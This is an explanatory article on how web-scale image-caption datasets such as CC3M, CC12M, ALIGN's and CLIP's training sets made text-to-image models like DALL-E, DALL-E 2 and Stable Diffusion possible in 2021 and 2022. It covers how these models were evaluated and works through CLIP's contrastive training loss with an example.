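# Web-scale image-caption pairs and the rise of text-to-image generation in 2021 and 2022

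## Text-to-image generation before 2021 and the two years that followed

A text-to-image model generates a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Researchers built the first ones with modern neural networks in 2015, but for about five years the pictures were small or garbled, and few people outside the field saw them. In January 2021 the AI company OpenAI announced DALL-E, which could draw a tapir made from an accordion or a radish in a tutu walking a dog. Its successor DALL-E 2 and two rivals, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, reached the public in 2022. By the end of that year, millions of people were making pictures with text-to-image models.

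Text-to-image models learn from image-caption pairs, each consisting of an image and text that supposedly describes it. The older models used small collections with captions that people had written for the purpose. The newer ones used hundreds of millions of pairs from web pages, where the text appeared next to the image for some other reason.

### What the model has to do, and how it learns to do it

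A caption leaves much of a picture unspecified. OpenAI's *DALL·E* (2021), the announcement of the first model, gives the example of a painting of a capybara sitting in a field at sunrise. Countless pictures fit that caption, and depending on which way the animal faces, the picture may need a shadow that the caption never mentions. The model has to fill in such details itself. It can also struggle with details the prompt does specify. If the prompt is a hedgehog in a red hat, yellow gloves, a blue shirt and green trousers, the model has to put each colour on the right garment. OpenAI admitted that DALL·E confused the colours more as the number of objects grew, and that rewording a caption without changing its meaning could make the model fail entirely.

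A neural network learns to do this from examples rather than from rules that someone writes. The network is a long chain of arithmetic with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and training changes them until they suit the task (Maerten and Soydaner, 2024, *From paintbrush to pixel*). The training program feeds in some examples, measures how far the output is from the wanted one, changes every parameter slightly in the direction that shrinks the error, and repeats this a very large number of times.

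DALL-E had 12 billion parameters, which take up about 24 gigabytes at two bytes each. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used in training, often given as a number of chips and a length of time. OpenAI's *CLIP*, which introduced a model that scores how well a text matches an image, reports training the best version on 256 graphics processors (GPUs) for two weeks, or about 86,000 GPU-hours.

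When training ends, the program keeps the parameters and no longer uses the images. Aditya Ramesh, who invented DALL-E, told VentureBeat (2023) that people often imagine instead that the model cuts and pastes from a database of pictures.

### Birds and street scenes, 2015 to 2020

Before deep learning, programs that illustrated a sentence arranged ready-made clip art into a collage. In 2015 Elman Mansimov and colleagues at the University of Toronto took an image generator called DRAW and made its output depend on a caption. The pictures measured only 32 by 32 pixels, about the size of a desktop icon. But the model could also illustrate captions unlike anything in its training data, such as a stop sign flying in blue skies, so it was doing more than reproducing photographs it had been trained on.

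A year later, Scott Reed and colleagues used a generative adversarial network (GAN) instead. A GAN consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into an image, and the discriminator estimates the probability that an image is a real one from the training data. Training uses these estimates to adjust the generator's weights, ideally until the discriminator can do no better than chance at telling real images from generated ones.

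Reed's generator also received an embedding of the caption, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts, so that the picture would match the caption. The network that produced these embeddings had first learned to match images with texts, using a training objective that OpenAI later described as "not unlike CLIP". So at least one ingredient of the 2021 systems was already in use in 2016, at small scale.

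Most of the work over the next four years went into better GANs:

- StackGAN and its successor StackGAN++ used generators at several resolutions to get larger and sharper pictures.
- AttnGAN (2018) added attention, a mechanism that lets the generator weigh individual words while it works on a particular part of the image. It also added a second training objective that rewarded a match between picture and text.
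- Other groups supplied extra information during training, for instance labels for the parts of an object, or masks that mark its outline.
- DF-GAN (2020) had the best published scores on the usual test when DALL-E came along.

These models learned from two main datasets. CUB-200 holds roughly 10,000 photographs of birds from 200 species. MS-COCO, which Microsoft released in 2014, holds about 123,000 photographs of everyday scenes, each with five captions written by paid annotators. Birds are easier to generate because each picture has one subject and the birds look somewhat alike. Reed's model generated plausible birds from captions. Its MS-COCO pictures looked encouraging from a distance, but their details were incoherent up close.

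The later GANs reduced this problem considerably but did not eliminate it. *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation* (Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues, 2021), the paper behind DALL-E, lists the faults that remained: distorted objects, objects in places that make no sense, and foregrounds that blend into the background. Better design also could not overcome the limits of the training data. A model trained only on birds can draw only birds, and a model trained on 123,000 snapshots has had little chance to learn what a watercolour looks like, and even less to learn what a hedgehog in a Christmas sweater looks like.

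Ramesh and colleagues thought the field had concentrated on finding better modelling assumptions for a fixed dataset. They wondered whether the real limit was the size of the datasets and models. They trained on 250 million image-caption pairs, about two thousand times as many images as in MS-COCO.

### How researchers measured progress

To compare models' image quality, researchers mostly relied on MS-COCO, even after they had stopped training on it. They gave each model captions from the part of the dataset reserved for testing, usually 30,000 of them, and compared its pictures with real photographs. The test is narrow because the captions are literal descriptions of ordinary scenes, which few people use an image generator to make. A good result on MS-COCO also doesn't guarantee a good result on other subjects. DALL-E came close to the best GAN on MS-COCO but did far worse than the best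 GAN on the bird photographs.

DALL-E's test was also zero-shot, meaning that the model had not trained on the benchmark's own training data, while the GANs had. Zero-shot testing makes a benchmark harder to game, and OpenAI checked this with CLIP on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. Fitting a small classifier to ImageNet's own examples raised CLIP's accuracy there by almost 10%, but average accuracy did not improve on seven other datasets chosen to test whether such gains carry over, so the gain was specific to ImageNet.

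Leakage can undermine zero-shot claims, because a model trained on a large part of the web may well have seen the test images. Ramesh and colleagues checked for this and found about 21% of the MS-COCO test images in DALL-E's training data, though without their MS-COCO captions. Excluding those images barely changed the scores, so the result stands.

The usual score for the pictures themselves is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. A program passes the real and the generated images through Inception, an image-recognition network, and records the numbers that one of its last layers computes for each image. It then summarises each of the two collections by its mean μ and its covariance Σ (how the numbers vary together) and calculates, with r for real and g for generated:

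FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

FID is 0 for two image collections with identical statistics, and lower is better. The formula doesn't use the captions, so a model that ignored its prompts and produced convincing snapshots at random would get an excellent FID.

The score is also sensitive to fine texture, sometimes more than a human viewer would be. DALL-E's images lacked fine detail because the model worked on heavily compressed versions of the pictures. On the original images, its FID was within two points of the best GAN's. When Ramesh and colleagues slightly blurred all the images, including the real ones, DALL-E led by about six points. The blurring can be seen as a fair correction or as one that conveniently favored DALL-E. Either way, a difference of a few points between two models is weak evidence on its own.

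Models can also be compared through human preference tests, in which raters see a caption and a picture from each of two models, and say which picture looks more realistic and which fits the caption better. Against DF-GAN, with five votes on each comparison, DALL-E won 90% of the time on realism and 93% on fit. However, DALL-E had generated 512 candidates for each caption, from which a CLIP-type model picked the best one, and the paper describes no such selection for DF-GAN. This difference must account for some of DALL-E's margin, though it is hard to believe that it accounts for all of it, given how the GAN pictures looked. Results from preference tests also can't be compared directly across papers, since each test uses different rival models, prompts and raters.

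### Twenty months

The table gives the main releases in order.

| Date | Release | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| 5 January 2021 | DALL-E and CLIP (OpenAI) | An image generator, and a model that scores how well a text matches an image |
| August 2021 | LAION-400M | An open dataset of 400 million image-caption pairs from the web |
| December 2021 | GLIDE (OpenAI) | A diffusion model that follows a text prompt |
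| December 2021 | Latent diffusion (researchers in Munich and Heidelberg, with the company Runway) | Diffusion on compressed images, which saves computing power |
| March 2022 | LAION-5B | An open dataset of more than 5 billion pairs |
| 6 April 2022 | DALL-E 2 (OpenAI) | A diffusion model that uses CLIP's embeddings |
| May 2022 | Imagen (Google) | A diffusion model with a text encoder that had learned from text alone |
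| June 2022 | Parti (Google) | A generator that, like the first DALL-E, builds an image piece by piece as a sequence |
| 12 July 2022 | Midjourney's open beta | A paid service inside the chat program Discord |
| 22 August 2022 | Stable Diffusion (Stability AI and partners) | A latent diffusion model that anyone could download |

VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts DALL-E for generating images from text* confirms that DALL-E and CLIP came out on the same day. OpenAI's later timeline of its work dates the first DALL-E to December 2020, which is a month too early. Vice reported that Midjourney opened to everyone for 24 hours on a Monday night to test its servers, then opened the beta fully that Wednesday. That would be 13 July 2022, but Midjourney's own announcement is dated 12 July.

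Most of the systems in the second half of the table are diffusion models. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and generates a picture by starting from pure noise. The table includes no GANs, although *Synthetic Images Everywhere*, a review of the year 2022, mistakenly describes the first DALL-E as one. The review dates diffusion models to 2015, the year of Mansimov's 32-pixel pictures. Diffusion models attracted little notice for the next several years.

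Mixing up the colours of objects remained a weakness throughout this period. Two years after OpenAI acknowledged the problem in DALL-E, the AI researcher Matt White told VentureBeat that DALL-E 2 might still draw a red dog in a brown shirt when asked for a brown dog in a red shirt.

### How many people used them in 2022

OpenAI opened DALL-E 2 to the public gradually. It started in April 2022 with 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users, then admitted about 1,000 people a week. On 20 July it began inviting a million people from the waiting list (OpenAI, *DALL·E now available in beta*, 2022), and on 28 September it dropped the list (Silicon Republic, *DALL-E is now available to everyone without a waitlist*, 2022). By then, more than 1.5 million users were making over 2 million images a day, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022). Five weeks later, OpenAI's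 *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022) reported more than 3 million users and over 4 million images a day. Both counts had roughly doubled, so the average stayed at a little over one image per user per day.

Midjourney grew about as fast with far fewer staff. In the summer of 2022, its founder, David Holz, said the company had about ten employees and several hundred thousand customers, who made millions of images a day. The Decoder's *Midjourney CEO in 10 years Xbox AI will dream your video game*, which reported his remarks, put the number of active users on the company's Discord server at about a million. The cheapest plan cost $10 a month for 200 images.

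All these numbers come from the companies or their founders, who had good reason to round up and didn't define exactly what counts as a user. The order of magnitude is probably right. Use of Stable Diffusion is harder to count, because anyone could run a copy at home.

### The question

People in the field give different accounts of whether they expected the rapid progress of 2021 and 2022, which followed five years of slow progress with GANs. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist whose team had generated unusually realistic images in 2016, told VentureBeat that it had been "clear for years that this future was coming fast". In 2016, Clune had told a journalist that within a few years people would describe any image they liked and AI would produce it. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, said in the same VentureBeat article that the success of diffusion had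 surprised most researchers in the area.

The jump could have come from resources that had been building up, namely the pairs on the web and the computing power to learn from them, or from new ideas about how to build and train a model. The first possibility is called an overhang, a stock of data or computing power that has built up unused and gives a sudden gain once a method can use it. If there was a large overhang in 2020, a method similar to the existing ones should have done much better once it was trained on enough pairs. Without one, more pairs would have improved the GANs of 2020 only a little.

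## Alt-text and the first large caption datasets

Many of the image-caption pairs on the web come from alt-text, the text in a web page's image tag that stands in for the image when someone cannot see it. In HTML, the language of web pages, the tag for a photograph might look like this:

```html
<img src="premiere-0417.jpg" alt="Former Miss World Priyanka Chopra on the red carpet">
```

The browser fetches the picture from the address after `src` and normally shows the words after `alt` only if the picture fails to load. A screen reader, a program that reads pages aloud for blind and partially sighted people, speaks those words in place of the picture.

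Accessibility is the official reason to write alt-text, but most site owners don't write it. In *Conceptual Captions*, a Google blog post, Sharma and Soricut (2018) wrote that only "a very small fraction" of web images have human-written alt-text. Other alt-text exists for commercial reasons. Because search engines use alt-text, some site owners fill it with terms they hope to rank for. Online shops use software to insert product names, which can go wrong. *DINOv2 Meets Text* (2024) lists "~product.metadata.name~" among the poor captions in its data, apparently a shop template that the software never filled in.

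Nothing in HTML forces alt-text to describe the image, and much of it doesn't. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision*, found "alt_img", "1920x1080" and "cristina" each attached to more than ten different images. Some alt-text is just a file name, though "file frankfurt airport skyline 2017 05 jpg" is still a usable description. Desai, Kaul and colleagues (2021), in *RedCaps*, noticed that "image may contain" was one of the most common phrases in a large alt-text dataset, and suspected that software had written those captions.

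Even careful alt-text is written for people reading the page. For example, readers looking at a red carpet photo want to know which actor it shows, but a description of the dress's colour would be more useful for training a text-to-image model.

Researchers built datasets from alt-text and from the captions on photo-sharing sites. The table lists the main ones, with MS-COCO for comparison.

| Dataset | Year | Size | Source of the text | Public? |
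|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBU Captions | 2011 | 1 million | Flickr captions | Yes |
| MS-COCO | 2014 | 123,000 images, five captions each | Paid annotators | Yes |
| YFCC100M | 2014 | 99.2 million photos, 0.8 million videos | Flickr titles, descriptions and tags | Yes |
| Conceptual Captions (CC3M) | 2018 | 3.3 million | Alt-text, heavily cleaned | Yes |
| Conceptual 12M (CC12M) | 2021 | 12.4 million | Alt-text, less heavily cleaned | Yes |
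| RedCaps | 2021 | 12 million | Titles of Reddit posts | Yes |
| DALL-E's training set | 2021 | 250 million | Mixed, mostly unnamed | No |
| CLIP's training set | 2021 | 400 million | Unnamed | No |
| ALIGN's training set | 2021 | 1.8 billion | Alt-text, lightly cleaned | No |

### Photographs from Flickr

The first collection with a million pairs came from Flickr, a site where people post photographs with their own captions. For *Im2Text*, Ordonez, Kulkarni and Berg (2011) sent Flickr a huge number of search queries and filtered the results. According to Desai and colleagues, a caption had to contain at least one preposition and two words from a hand-made list. Requiring a preposition is a simple way to find descriptive captions, since a caption with "over" or "between" often says where things are.

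Ordonez and colleagues wanted to caption new photographs by finding similar ones in the collection and reusing their captions. The filter kept some captions that suit this purpose, such as "A stone bridge over a peaceful river." It also kept "A walk around the lake near our house with Abby", which has three prepositions but describes little that a stranger could see.

YFCC100M was a hundred times larger and almost unfiltered. Yahoo, which then owned Flickr, gathered photos and videos that users had uploaded between 2004 and 2014 under Creative Commons licences, which permit reuse on certain conditions (Thomee, Elizalde and colleagues, *YFCC100M*, 2015). The dataset excluded only items that users had marked as "screenshot" or "other". Each item came with any title, description and tags its owner had typed.

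*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) reports that only 15 million of the 100 million photos in YFCC100M had a title or description in natural English. OpenAI had considered the dataset for CLIP and found that many titles were automatic file names and many "descriptions" were camera exposure settings. The photos usable for caption training still outnumbered the images in MS-COCO by more than a hundred to one, but they made a dataset only about the size of ImageNet, which computer vision researchers had been using for a decade.

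### Cleaning alt-text: Conceptual Captions

Google's CC3M was the first of these datasets to draw on alt-text from the web at large. *Conceptual Captions* (Sharma, Ding and colleagues, 2018) describes how a program processed over 5 billion images and their alt-text, taken from about a billion English web pages, in five steps. The red-carpet caption in the tag above is one of Google's examples of the result.

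1. The program kept only JPEG images with both sides longer than 400 pixels and the longer side at most twice the shorter. It also removed images that set off a pornography detector. This step discarded more than 65% of the candidates.
2. It then analysed the grammar of the alt-text. A caption needed a noun, a preposition and a determiner such as "the", and its first word needed a capital letter. The program also rejected captions with too many nouns, too much repetition or words too rare to appear five times in English Wikipedia. "Ferrari dice" failed here. Only about 3% of captions passed.
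3. An image classifier assigned labels to each picture, usually between 5 and 20. If no word of the caption matched a label, the program dropped the pair, which removed about 60% of those left. "The meaning of life" failed at this point.
4. About 10 million pairs remained, and most of their captions contained proper names. The program looked the names up in Google's database of people, places and things and replaced each with a general word. "Former Miss World Priyanka Chopra on the red carpet" became "actor on the red carpet". Dates and places simply disappeared, and when two names in a row both turned into "actor", the program merged them into "actors". About 20% of the captions were too short or too garbled afterwards, and the program dropped them.
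5. Finally, it kept only captions in which every remaining concept had more than 100 mentions in the collection. About 55% qualified.

The result was 3.3 million pairs, or one for every 1,500 starting images. Three raters judged each caption in a sample of about 4,000, and 90% of the captions got a "good" rating from at least two of them.

Google replaced names in CC3M because it built the dataset to train models that write captions, and names caused problems for them. When Sharma and colleagues trained such a model on captions with the names left in, it described a photograph of the Australian singer Jimmy Barnes in Sydney as Justin Bieber at the Billboard Music Awards. For image generation, however, replacing names is a drawback. A model that has only seen the word "actor" cannot learn to draw a particular actor, and the same is true of landmarks.

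The strict filters were also a choice, since Sharma and Soricut wrote in 2018 that other settings could produce about ten times as many pairs, with lower precision. So at least one company had the raw material for a much larger dataset more than two years before DALL-E, and discarded nearly all of it because it needed clean captions for its intended use. This is decent evidence that more pairs were available than were being used, though it doesn't show whether an image generator of 2018 could have learned much from them.

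### Paid captions and found text

Annotators' captions describe what is in the picture because annotators are paid to do that, but these captions are expensive to collect. Changpinyo, Sharma and colleagues (2021) point out in *Conceptual 12M* that captions take more time and money to collect than image-classification labels, because they are longer and people are less likely to agree on them. At a hypothetical ten cents per caption, MS-COCO's roughly 600,000 captions would cost about $60,000, and one caption each for 400 million images would cost $40 million. Text already on the web costs almost nothing per caption once the cleaning program works.

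Found text also covers a wider range of things. MS-COCO labels 80 classes of object, while the captions in CC3M mention about 16,000 types of thing. The counts measure different things, but the gap is large enough that this hardly matters. Sharma and colleagues trained the same captioning models on each dataset and compared their captions. Given a cartoon of a businessman, one model trained on MS-COCO described a stuffed animal on a table and another described a fish on the side of a car, while both models trained on CC3M described a cartoon businessman. MS-COCO consists of photographs, so models trained on it, including image generators, had no cartoons to learn from.

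### Looser filters, and a different source

Changpinyo and colleagues at Google took up the idea of trading precision for size. They kept CC3M's check that some word of the caption matched the image, but loosened the rules that applied to the image or the text alone. For instance, the longer side of an image could now be up to 2.5 times the shorter, and captions no longer needed a preposition or a capital letter. They kept the names of places and things but, for privacy, replaced people's names with a placeholder, which appears in about a quarter of the captions.

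CC12M was almost four times as large as CC3M, with captions twice as long on average. Two annotators rated 100 of its pairs and found that the text fitted the image well in 76.6% of them, compared with the 90.3% Google had reported for CC3M. The comparison is rough because the samples and rating scales differed, but one would expect some loss of quality.

In exchange, the dataset gained many concepts that CC3M had hardly contained:

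| Word | Captions in CC3M | Captions in CC12M |
|---|---|---|
| mangosteen | 0 | 212 |
| sumo | 1 | 661 |
| pokemon | 1 | 8,615 |
| cyberpunk | 5 | 5,247 |
| jellyfish | 456 | 2,901 |

A fourfold increase in size cannot explain most of these jumps. The web already had plenty of pictures of Pokémon in 2018, but CC3M's cleaning deliberately removed specific words, either by replacing them with general ones or by dropping captions with rare concepts.

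Desai and colleagues at the University of Michigan tried another approach. They argued that the quality of a caption depends on where it comes from and why someone wrote it, and that alt-text is a poor source because it is an afterthought. On Reddit, a discussion site, people post a picture and a title together for others to look at. The team picked 350 of the site's communities by hand, mostly ones for photography, animals, food and hobbies, and collected posts from 2008 to 2020. They needed little cleaning. They dropped posts with fewer than two upvotes, cut out text in brackets such as image sizes, and removed pictures in which a detector found a face. (Most of the 1.2 million faces it found were masked faces, statues or animals, but the team removed those as well.)

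The captions in RedCaps are livelier than alt-text. Some are precise ("male northern cardinal"), but others are useless without the community's name, like the "mlem!" under a photograph of a Shiba Inu. Human judges preferred captions from models trained on RedCaps over those from models trained on CC3M, though RedCaps is also nearly four times as large. Hand-picking communities would be hard to scale to hundreds of millions of pairs.

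Some of these public datasets also shrink over time. SBU Captions, CC3M and RedCaps contain web addresses instead of pictures, so a pair is lost when someone deletes its picture. Desai and colleagues found that SBU Captions and CC3M had already lost some pairs by 2021.

### CLIP's 400 million pairs and DALL-E's 250 million

OpenAI built its own collection for CLIP because it found YFCC100M too small. Radford and colleagues began with a list of 500,000 search queries. The list contained every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, pairs of words that occur together much more often than by chance, and the titles of Wikipedia articles that enough people searched for. They also added any missing entries from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. Then they looked for images whose accompanying text included one of the queries, and took at most 20,000 image-text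 pairs per query.

The cap kept common subjects from crowding out rare ones. Without it, a few queries such as "woman" or "red" could have supplied a large share of the data. If each pair counts towards one query, 400 million pairs average only 800 per query, and at most 20,000 of the 500,000 queries can have reached the cap. Most queries were therefore for fairly rare subjects, for which OpenAI presumably took every pair it could find.

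Ramesh and colleagues ran their early DALL-E experiments on CC3M, with models of up to 1.2 billion parameters, and then collected 250 million pairs for the full model. They reused some of CC3M's filters. Captions had to be in English, long enough, and free of boilerplate such as "photographed on" followed by a date. The team also excluded images with one side more than twice as long as the other, because training used square crops, and a square cut from a very wide image might miss the object that the caption mentions.

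OpenAI disclosed less about where CLIP's pairs came from. Radford and colleagues mention only "a variety of publicly available sources on the Internet". They don't identify the sites, the search tool, or whether the text was alt-text, titles or something else. OpenAI never released the dataset, and the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) still lists it as unreleased.

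Ramesh and colleagues trained DALL-E on 250 million pairs from CC3M, Wikipedia, a filtered part of YFCC100M and "the internet". If the filtered part was about as large as the 15 million photos left after CLIP's filter, and Wikipedia supplied another 5 million or so, the first three sources make up roughly a tenth of the total.

### ALIGN: scale against noise

Google's ALIGN is a matching model similar to CLIP, and Jia and colleagues trained it on 1.8 billion pairs. They began in the same way as CC3M, with English alt-text from the web, but skipped most of the cleaning. No step checked the grammar, compared the text with the image or replaced names. The remaining rules were simple:

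- An image needed a shorter side of more than 200 pixels and a longer side less than three times that length. Pornographic images went, and so did any image with more than 1,000 different alt-texts.
- To keep the tests fair, the team removed near-copies of images from the benchmarks it planned to use.
- Alt-text that more than ten images shared was out, which got rid of "alt_img" and the like.
- The text had to be between 3 and 20 words long, and to contain only words and word pairs from the 100 million most frequent ones in the raw data. This removed strings of computer code.

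Jia and colleagues argued that the scale of such a dataset can make up for its noise. They tested this by training the same model on different amounts of data and then checking how well it found the right caption for photographs from MS-COCO, which it had not trained on.

| Training data | Right caption ranked first |
|---|---|
| CC3M, 3 million clean pairs | 18.9% |
| ALIGN, 3 million noisy pairs | 8.1% |
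| ALIGN, 6 million | 15.8% |
| ALIGN, 12 million | 23.8% |
| ALIGN, 10% of the data (about 180 million) | 52.0% |
| ALIGN, all 1.8 billion | 55.4% |

At equal size, training on the clean data gave much better results. But 6 million noisy pairs did nearly as well as 3 million clean ones, and 12 million did better. On this test, a clean pair was as useful as two to four noisy ones. Google had discarded about 1,500 images for every pair it kept in CC3M. Many of those would also have failed ALIGN's rules, but anyone able to train on more data still lost far more than they gained by cleaning so strictly.

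The last two rows show that the final tenfold increase in data raised the score by only 3.4 percentage points, and a smaller model gained less than one point from it. Most of the improvement came from the first 180 million pairs, fewer than DALL-E used. The experiment also tested only how well models match images with captions. Bad captions might harm an image generator more, since it has to learn what each word should look like, and OpenAI later had success with recaptioning, using a model to write new descriptions that replace the text found on the web.

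ALIGN and CLIP reached nearly the same zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, 76.4% and 76.2%, although ALIGN was trained on 4.5 times as many pairs. OpenAI's query list and cap may have made up for CLIP's smaller dataset, but the two models also differ in their networks and training, so this comparison alone cannot show whether they did.

### Rebuilding CLIP's collection from a public archive

*Demystifying CLIP Data* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2023) later tested the value of OpenAI's recipe more directly. Xu's team at Meta suspected that CLIP succeeded mainly because of its data, and less because of its architecture or training objective. Other groups, including the makers of the open dataset LAION, had tried to imitate OpenAI's dataset by using CLIP to select good pairs. Xu's team wanted to avoid relying on CLIP, so they reconstructed the query list from OpenAI's short description of it.

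The MetaCLIP method starts from Common Crawl, a public archive of crawled web pages. Without analyzing the images, a program searches the captions for each of the 500,000 queries and discards any pair whose caption contains none of them. If a query has fewer than 20,000 matches, the program keeps them all. If it has more, the program keeps a random sample, so a query with 2 million matches would contribute about one in a hundred.

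Xu and colleagues then trained a model with the same architecture and training settings as CLIP, so that only the data differed. With 400 million pairs, it reached 70.8% on ImageNet, against 68.3% for OpenAI's model of the same size. With a billion pairs and the same training time, it reached 72.4%.

A public archive and a method described in a few sentences were enough to match OpenAI's dataset and slightly beat it, so OpenAI probably did not depend on a special private source. Common Crawl has been collecting pages since 2008, so a university group could in principle have gathered similar pairs years before CLIP, if it had known they were worth gathering.

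The recipe is itself an idea, however, and perhaps an important one. Chuang, Li and colleagues (2025) warn in *MetaCLIP 2*, the successor to MetaCLIP, that training on the web's raw distribution of subjects produces a bad model. But Jia and colleagues deliberately kept the natural distribution for ALIGN and still got a good model. Their rule against widely shared alt-text may have balanced the data slightly by accident, or 1.8 billion pairs may include enough rare subjects anyway.

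MetaCLIP 2 extends the method to other languages. CC3M, CLIP, DALL-E and the main version of ALIGN had all used only English text, which left out a large part of the web. Earlier attempts to add other languages tended to make models worse in English. For example, Jia and colleagues trained a second ALIGN on 1.8 billion pairs in more than 100 languages, and it averaged 90.2 on an English retrieval test, compared with 92.2 for the main version. For MetaCLIP 2, Chuang's team trained from scratch on pairs from around the world, and a large version of the model beat its English-only equivalent on ImageNet by 0.8 percentage points.

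## CLIP: learning to match images with captions

CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, scores how well a text fits an image. "Contrastive" means that the model learns by comparing correct pairings of image and text with incorrect ones. CLIP cannot generate images itself, but OpenAI published CLIP's code and weights and not DALL-E's, so people outside the company who wanted to make pictures from text in 2021 often built on CLIP.

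### How the training works

CLIP consists of two networks. The image encoder turns a picture into an embedding, and the text encoder turns a caption into an embedding of the same length (768 numbers in the best version). CLIP processes pictures and captions separately and compares only the finished embeddings, so a program can embed a million pictures once and then compare them with any new text with little computation.

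Both encoders start with random weights, and at first their embeddings mean nothing. Radford and colleagues trained them by repeating these steps:

1. The program takes a batch of N image-caption pairs from the training data.
2. The encoders compute N image embeddings and N caption embeddings.
3. The program calculates the cosine similarity of every image with every caption. This gives an N by N table, with the N true pairs on the diagonal and N² − N wrong pairings everywhere else.
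4. It divides every entry by a number called the temperature and converts each row into probabilities, which amount to a guess about which caption belongs to that image. It does the same with each column to guess which image belongs to each caption.
5. It adjusts the weights of both encoders so that the true pairs get higher probabilities.

Nobody has to collect wrong pairings, because the other captions in the batch supply them for free.

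With s_ij for the cosine similarity of image i and caption j, and τ for the temperature, the quantity that training tries to reduce is:

L = −(1/2N) Σ_i [ log( exp(s_ii/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij/τ) ) + log( exp(s_ii/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ji/τ) ) ]

The first logarithm covers the rows and the second covers the columns. Each is a standard cross-entropy loss, which penalizes the model for giving the right answer a low probability. The formula is called symmetric because it averages the two directions.

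Suppose a batch has only three pairs, and the half-trained encoders produce these similarities:

| | "a dog on a beach" | "a stone bridge over a river" | "a lake at dusk" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of the dog | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Photo of the bridge | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Photo of the lake | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The dog and bridge photos are each closest to their own captions, but the lake photo is closer to the bridge caption than to its own, perhaps because both captions mention water. Dividing the lake's row by the temperature of 0.1 gives 1, 3 and 2. The exponentials of these numbers are 2.7, 20.1 and 7.4, which add up to 30.2, so the right caption gets a probability of 7.4/30.2, or 0.245. The penalty is −ln 0.245 = 1.41. The dog's caption gets a probability of 0.84 (penalty 0.17), and the bridge's gets 0.94 (penalty 0.07). The average penalty over the three rows is 0.55.

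In the columns, which compare the three photos for each caption, the lake photo is still the best match for its own caption, with a probability of 0.67. The column penalties are 0.17, 0.35 and 0.41, and their average of 0.31 is lower than the rows' 0.55. The loss for the whole batch is the mean of these two averages, 0.43. Guessing would give a loss of ln 3, about 1.10. The next adjustment will mostly push the lake photo towards its own caption and away from the bridge's.

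The temperature sets how strongly small differences in similarity affect the loss. If it were 0.01 instead of 0.1, the right caption in the lake row would have a probability of about 0.00005 and a penalty of 10. Researchers usually have to find a good temperature by trial and error, but Radford and colleagues had the model learn it during training, starting from 0.07. They kept it from falling below 0.01 because lower values made training unstable.

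### Batch size, hardware and time

The real batches held 32,768 pairs, so each table had more than a billion entries. In a batch of three, the model may only need to tell a dog from a bridge, but a batch of 32,768 web images probably contains hundreds of dogs, so picking the right caption takes some knowledge of breeds, settings and styles.

OpenAI trained eight versions of CLIP, each for 32 passes through the 400 million pairs, or 12.8 billion images counting repeats. Five versions used a ResNet, a design from 2015, as the image encoder, and three used the newer Vision Transformer. The largest Vision Transformer trained for 12 days on 256 GPUs, plus one more pass at a higher resolution, and became the best CLIP model. The largest ResNet took 18 days on 592 GPUs, about three and a half times as many GPU-hours.

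### Why matching was cheaper than writing captions

OpenAI first trained an image network and a transformer (the type of network behind modern language models) together to write each picture's caption word by word. Radford and colleagues found this hard to scale up. The transformer had 63 million parameters and used twice as much computing power as the image network.

"Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision", the paper that introduced CLIP, compared how fast different training tasks taught a model to recognise ImageNet's classes without using ImageNet's own examples. Predicting only which words occur in the caption, in no particular order (a "bag of words"), was three times faster than predicting the full caption. Matching the bag of words to the right image instead of predicting it was another four times faster, or about twelve times faster than predicting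 the full caption.

This is likely because web captions are so unpredictable. A photo of a dog on a beach might be captioned "Bella's first swim", "golden retriever puppy" or "Cornwall 2014". If a model has to predict the exact words, much of its training goes to details that can't be inferred from the picture. A model that matches images with captions only has to score "Bella's first swim" higher for this picture than the thousands of other captions in the batch.

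These factors come from one team's experiments with a fairly small image network. The fourfold gain also applies to the bag-of-words encoder, while the finished CLIP used a transformer for its text. If the factor of twelve held at full size, a captioning model as good as CLIP would have needed close to 900,000 GPU-hours instead of 74,000. A rich company could have paid for that in 2021, but it would have been a significant expense.

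In this easier task, a model learns only what it needs to tell the captions in a batch apart, and a batch will rarely contain two pictures that differ only in the colour of a car. Radford and colleagues tested CLIP on images from security cameras, with at least six descriptions to choose from, and it picked the right one 91.8% of the time. Then they added a description that was nearly right, such as "parking lot with red car" where the car was white. Accuracy dropped to 51.1%, and CLIP chose the nearly right description in 40.7% of cases. It was also poor at counting objects. These weaknesses also affect any use of CLIP to check whether a picture fits its prompt.

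### From 11.5% to 76.2% on ImageNet

To classify a picture with CLIP, a program writes a caption for each possible class, embeds all the captions, and picks the one most similar to the image. The wording of the captions matters. ImageNet's 1,000 classes include both the bird and the machine called "crane", so the word alone is ambiguous. Using the template "A photo of a {label}." instead of the label alone raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and averaging the embeddings of 80 different phrasings added another 3.5.

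The best CLIP model reached 76.2% this way, about the same as the original ResNet-50, which was trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled pictures. Radford and colleagues knew of only one earlier model that had been tested in a similar way. This was Visual N-Grams, a 2017 model that linked photographs to words and short phrases, and it reached 11.5%.

Contrastive training doesn't deserve the credit for the whole difference. By OpenAI's estimate, CLIP trained on ten times as much data as Visual N-Grams and probably used over a thousand times as much training compute. Two smaller experiments help to separate the causes:

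- OpenAI trained a modest CLIP model on YFCC100M, the Flickr collection that Visual N-Grams had used. It matched the old 11.5% within one day on a single GPU.
- A CLIP model of the same type, trained fully on the 15 million YFCC100M photos with usable English text, reached 31.3%. On an equally large sample of OpenAI's own pairs, it reached 27.6%.

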